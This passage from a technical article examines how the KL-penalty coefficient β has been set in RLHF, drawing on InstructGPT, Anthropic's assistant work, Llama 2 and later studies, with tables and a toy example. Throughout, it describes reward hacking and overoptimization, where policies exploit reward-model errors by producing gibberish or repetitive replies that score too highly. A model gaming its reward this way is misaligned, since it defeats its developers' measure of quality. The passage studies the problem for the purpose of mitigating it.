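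The total penalty rises as the coefficient β falls, because the policy moves so much further from the supervised model. Even modest changes in β therefore matter. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.05 took the policy five times as far from the supervised model.

### Restoring lost abilities with pretraining text

InstructGPT provides the clearest evidence on what β can and can't do. Ouyang and colleagues used a default β of 0.02, at which 10 nats cost 0.2 points, equivalent to a 55% preference. Their policies lost ground to GPT-3 on public tests, and they tried two remedies. One was to raise β. The other was to mix pretraining text into the training, which added this term to the objective:

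γ × average of log π(x), over samples x of the pretraining text

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" set γ, the weight on the pretraining loss, to 27.8 and used eight times as many pretraining samples as reinforcement learning episodes. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
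|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense completion) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of what RLHF had lost, but with no worked examples in the prompt, the resulting model still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD v2, 59.9 to 64.3. Some of the losses also returned when training ran twice as long. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the mix started out better than GPT-3 on DROP and SQuAD v2 but ended slightly worse.

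The team tested the other remedy on the 1.3-billion-parameter model by setting γ to zero and raising β in steps up to 2.0, a hundred times the default. At that setting, each nat of divergence subtracts 2 points from the reward, so a policy has to be preferred 88% of the time to offset one nat. The scores on DROP and SQuAD v2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply.

The choice of reference model probably doesn't explain this failure, because the team measured divergence from the pretrained model in this sweep and reports similar results with the supervised model as the reference. The choice could have mattered because supervised fine-tuning had already caused some of the loss in performance, and a penalty for diverging from a supervised model can't restore what that model has lost. On DROP without worked examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 27.5 and a supervised version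 only 15.8.

A more likely explanation is that the two terms act on different text. The KL penalty compares the models only on the policy's responses to the training prompts, about 31,000 requests from customers. A policy can stay close to GPT-3 on those and still get worse at reading comprehension, because the same weights serve both. The pretraining term covers a much broader range of text. Maximizing the average log-probability of that text is equivalent to minimizing a forward KL divergence from it, so the policy loses reward for assigning low probability to anything common in the data, even text it would never write to a customer. Ouyang and colleagues likewise conclude that the pretraining data is critical for keeping the pretrained model's capabilities.

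The KL penalty was still needed even with pretraining text in the training mix. The team kept that text in, varied the penalty's weight, β, and asked people to rate the responses. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and at β = 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. Changing γ, the weight on the pretraining text, made little difference to the ratings. So the penalty improved the responses that people read, while the pretraining text preserved abilities that they didn't test.

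This is the closest any of these projects comes to deriving β from a stated reason. Ouyang and colleagues say the penalty is meant to mitigate overoptimization, and their default lies in the range that people rated best. But the ratings don't show what was wrong with the responses at β = 0, because raters would mark down garbled text as readily as a fluent answer that exploited the reward model. The experiment therefore distinguishes preserving abilities from improving responses more clearly than it distinguishes the two reasons for the penalty.

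### Smaller penalties and newer comparisons

Bai and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.001 in the same year. Their policies usually stayed within 100 nats of the starting model, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. A response that scores 0.1 points higher than another would be preferred 52.5% of the time. They write that the penalty probably had very little effect for most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Under the square-root rule, with the constant from the summarization policies, a coefficient of 0.001 would limit divergence only at about 38,000 nats, so something else, such as the size and number of the updates, must have kept it under 100.

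They tested for reward-model errors by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the model used for training gave higher scores. The scores stayed closer with larger reward models. The team cautions that the two models may share some errors, which the test would miss.

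They addressed this by extending the reward model's range. They trained the best policy they could, had people compare its responses, and added these comparisons to the old ones. They then trained new reward models and new policies, and repeated the process. A policy trained for high scores writes the high-scoring responses that the earlier data lacked, so the next reward model can learn to tell them apart. Bai and colleagues were also concerned that RLHF would make the policy's responses, and therefore the new comparisons, less varied, so they collected responses from several versions of the policy at once, again without raising β.

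Bai and colleagues had seen the kind of failure that concerned them earlier in the project. Many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The replies were fluent but lacked variety, and the reward model scored them too highly, so both reasons for the penalty apply. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that called for helpfulness. They traced it to their data, in which labelers had picked the more harmful of two responses. The reward model had therefore learned what to avoid, but very little about what makes a good answer to a sensitive question. A stronger penalty might have reduced the repetition, but it couldn't have supplied that information.

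Meta also used small coefficients for its chat models. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report β = 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. They say the penalty helps keep training stable and reduces reward hacking. They standardized the reward scores partly to balance them against the penalty, and they used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop training. Early stopping can also do much to limit divergence from the starting model, so the low values of β don't show how much the policies were restrained. The larger models may have had half the β because their reward was more reliable or because they were less likely to write badly, but both explanations are guesses.

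The table converts each setting into the cost of 10 nats, with a percentage only where the scores were unscaled log odds.

| Source | Task | β | Cost of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Style | adjusted to reach 6 or 10 nats | varies |
| Ziegler and colleagues | News summaries | 0.1 | 1 standard deviation |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 0.03 | 0.3 standard deviations |
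| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 0.05 | 0.5 points (62%) |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Following instructions | 0.02 | 0.2 points (55%) |
| Bai and colleagues | Assistant | 0.001 | 0.01 points (50.2%) |
| Touvron and colleagues | Assistant, smaller models | 0.01 | 0.1 standard deviations |
| Touvron and colleagues | Assistant, larger models | 0.005 | 0.05 standard deviations |

The values of β mostly fall over time, and some of the decline may reflect longer responses rather than growing trust in reward models. Summaries had at most 75 tokens in the 2019 project and about 48 in the 2020 one, while InstructGPT could write up to 1,000. If a policy diverges by the same amount per token, a 1,000-token response needs a β about 13 to 21 times smaller to receive the same total penalty.

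### Sweeps and recipes since 2024

If the penalty is needed because the reward model is unreliable, a better reward model should allow a smaller β. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters at several values of β. With the smaller model, overall performance dropped a lot as β shrank. The larger one was more robust, and the policy trained against it did better at a smaller β. The fluency reason doesn't predict this difference by itself, since both policies needed to write coherent text, although a larger reward model may also be better at recognizing bad writing.

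In the same experiment, a developer who tuned β on AlpacaEval 2 alone would have chosen the value that most reduced performance on other tests. The lowest β did best on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the responses, but it also lowered scores on grade-school mathematics problems. The reward models had been trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimizing harder for their scores was bound to raise GPT-4's ratings.

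In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) varied the penalty coefficient β for a one-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries and on dialogue. A lower β should give a higher divergence and a higher score, but their plots of score against divergence went up and down. They attribute this to noise in training, and they could not run many repeats. With this much noise, a sweep with one run per setting can easily pick the wrong β.

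Ackermann and colleagues connect the design of the penalty to the reward-model reason more directly than anyone else here. They say the penalty's main purpose is to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. So after retraining the reward model with reweighted labels, they also moved the reference to the latest policy, where the new reward model should be most accurate. They acknowledge that this effectively weakens the penalty, and they tested how much of their improvement came from the weakening. The table shows how often a gold reward model scored each policy's summaries above the human-written ones.

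| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, moving the reference only | 67.5% |
| Moving the reference and retraining the reward model once | 68.6% |
| Moving the reference and retraining the reward model twice | 71.7% |

Most of the gain came from moving the reference. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that motivated the method, because the policy in the second row moved further from the original model while the original reward model still scored it. If that reward model had been accurate only near the starting point, the summaries should have got worse. Perhaps the usual β of 0.05 was too high for this task. Lowering it in ordinary PPO helped, but less than the full method did.

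The retraining was also very mild, because the team raised the label weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. The 1.1-point difference between the second and third rows could be chance, since each row is a single run and PPO's win rate varied by a few points between random seeds in a similar experiment.

Moving the reference model is common when developers repeat RLHF in rounds. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) describes resetting it to each round's starting model as usual practice, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) does the same with the previous checkpoint. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) explains the penalty in each round as a way to prevent overoptimization. β then limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. If three rounds each move the policy 10 nats in the same direction, and distances measured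 as √KL add up, the policy ends about 90 nats from the original model. Resetting the reference is reasonable if each round brings a reward model suited to the new policy, but it does little to keep the writing close to the original. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* adds a separate term for training on supervised examples, much as InstructGPT did with pretraining text.

Settings from the past two years show no new consensus. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) used a fixed β of 0.2. According to Lambert, developers have mostly gone from controllers back to a small fixed coefficient, or to none for many reasoning models, and his group's open-instruct software uses 0.05. But *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) still uses a controller, which starts β at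 0.5 and targets 3 nats over responses of up to 200 tokens. For a 200-token response, that is 0.015 nats per token, compared with 0.42 in the 2019 sentiment task.

### When a better reward model allows a smaller penalty

If the penalty is meant to keep text fluent, the best β is the smallest one at which the text stays coherent and as varied as the product needs. Developers can find it by reading samples and measuring variety, and it needn't change when the reward model gets better at predicting which of two sensible responses people prefer. If the penalty is meant to keep the reward model reliable, the best β is the one at which people rate the responses highest. Developers would need to search for it again whenever they get a larger reward model or new comparisons, and should expect it to fall.

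In the four-response example, average true value under the original scores peaked at 0.46, near β = 1.2. Suppose new comparisons correct the reward model's score for the fluent wrong response from 4 to −1, while gibberish keeps its mistaken score of 8. The best β then falls to about 0.44, and the average true value rises to 1.78. The developer can't lower β much further, because at β = 0.3 gibberish makes up 83% of outputs. The penalty is still needed because the new comparisons fixed the error close to the reward model's training data but left the one far from it.

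If the reward model also learned the true value of gibberish, average quality would keep improving as β approached zero, so the reward model's errors would no longer justify a penalty. A penalty would still be needed to keep the ordinary response common. That response made up 89% of the original outputs, and its share would fall to 55% at β = 1 and 0.04% at β = 0.2. Whether that loss matters depends on what the model is for, so a developer would have to decide it separately from whether the scores are accurate.
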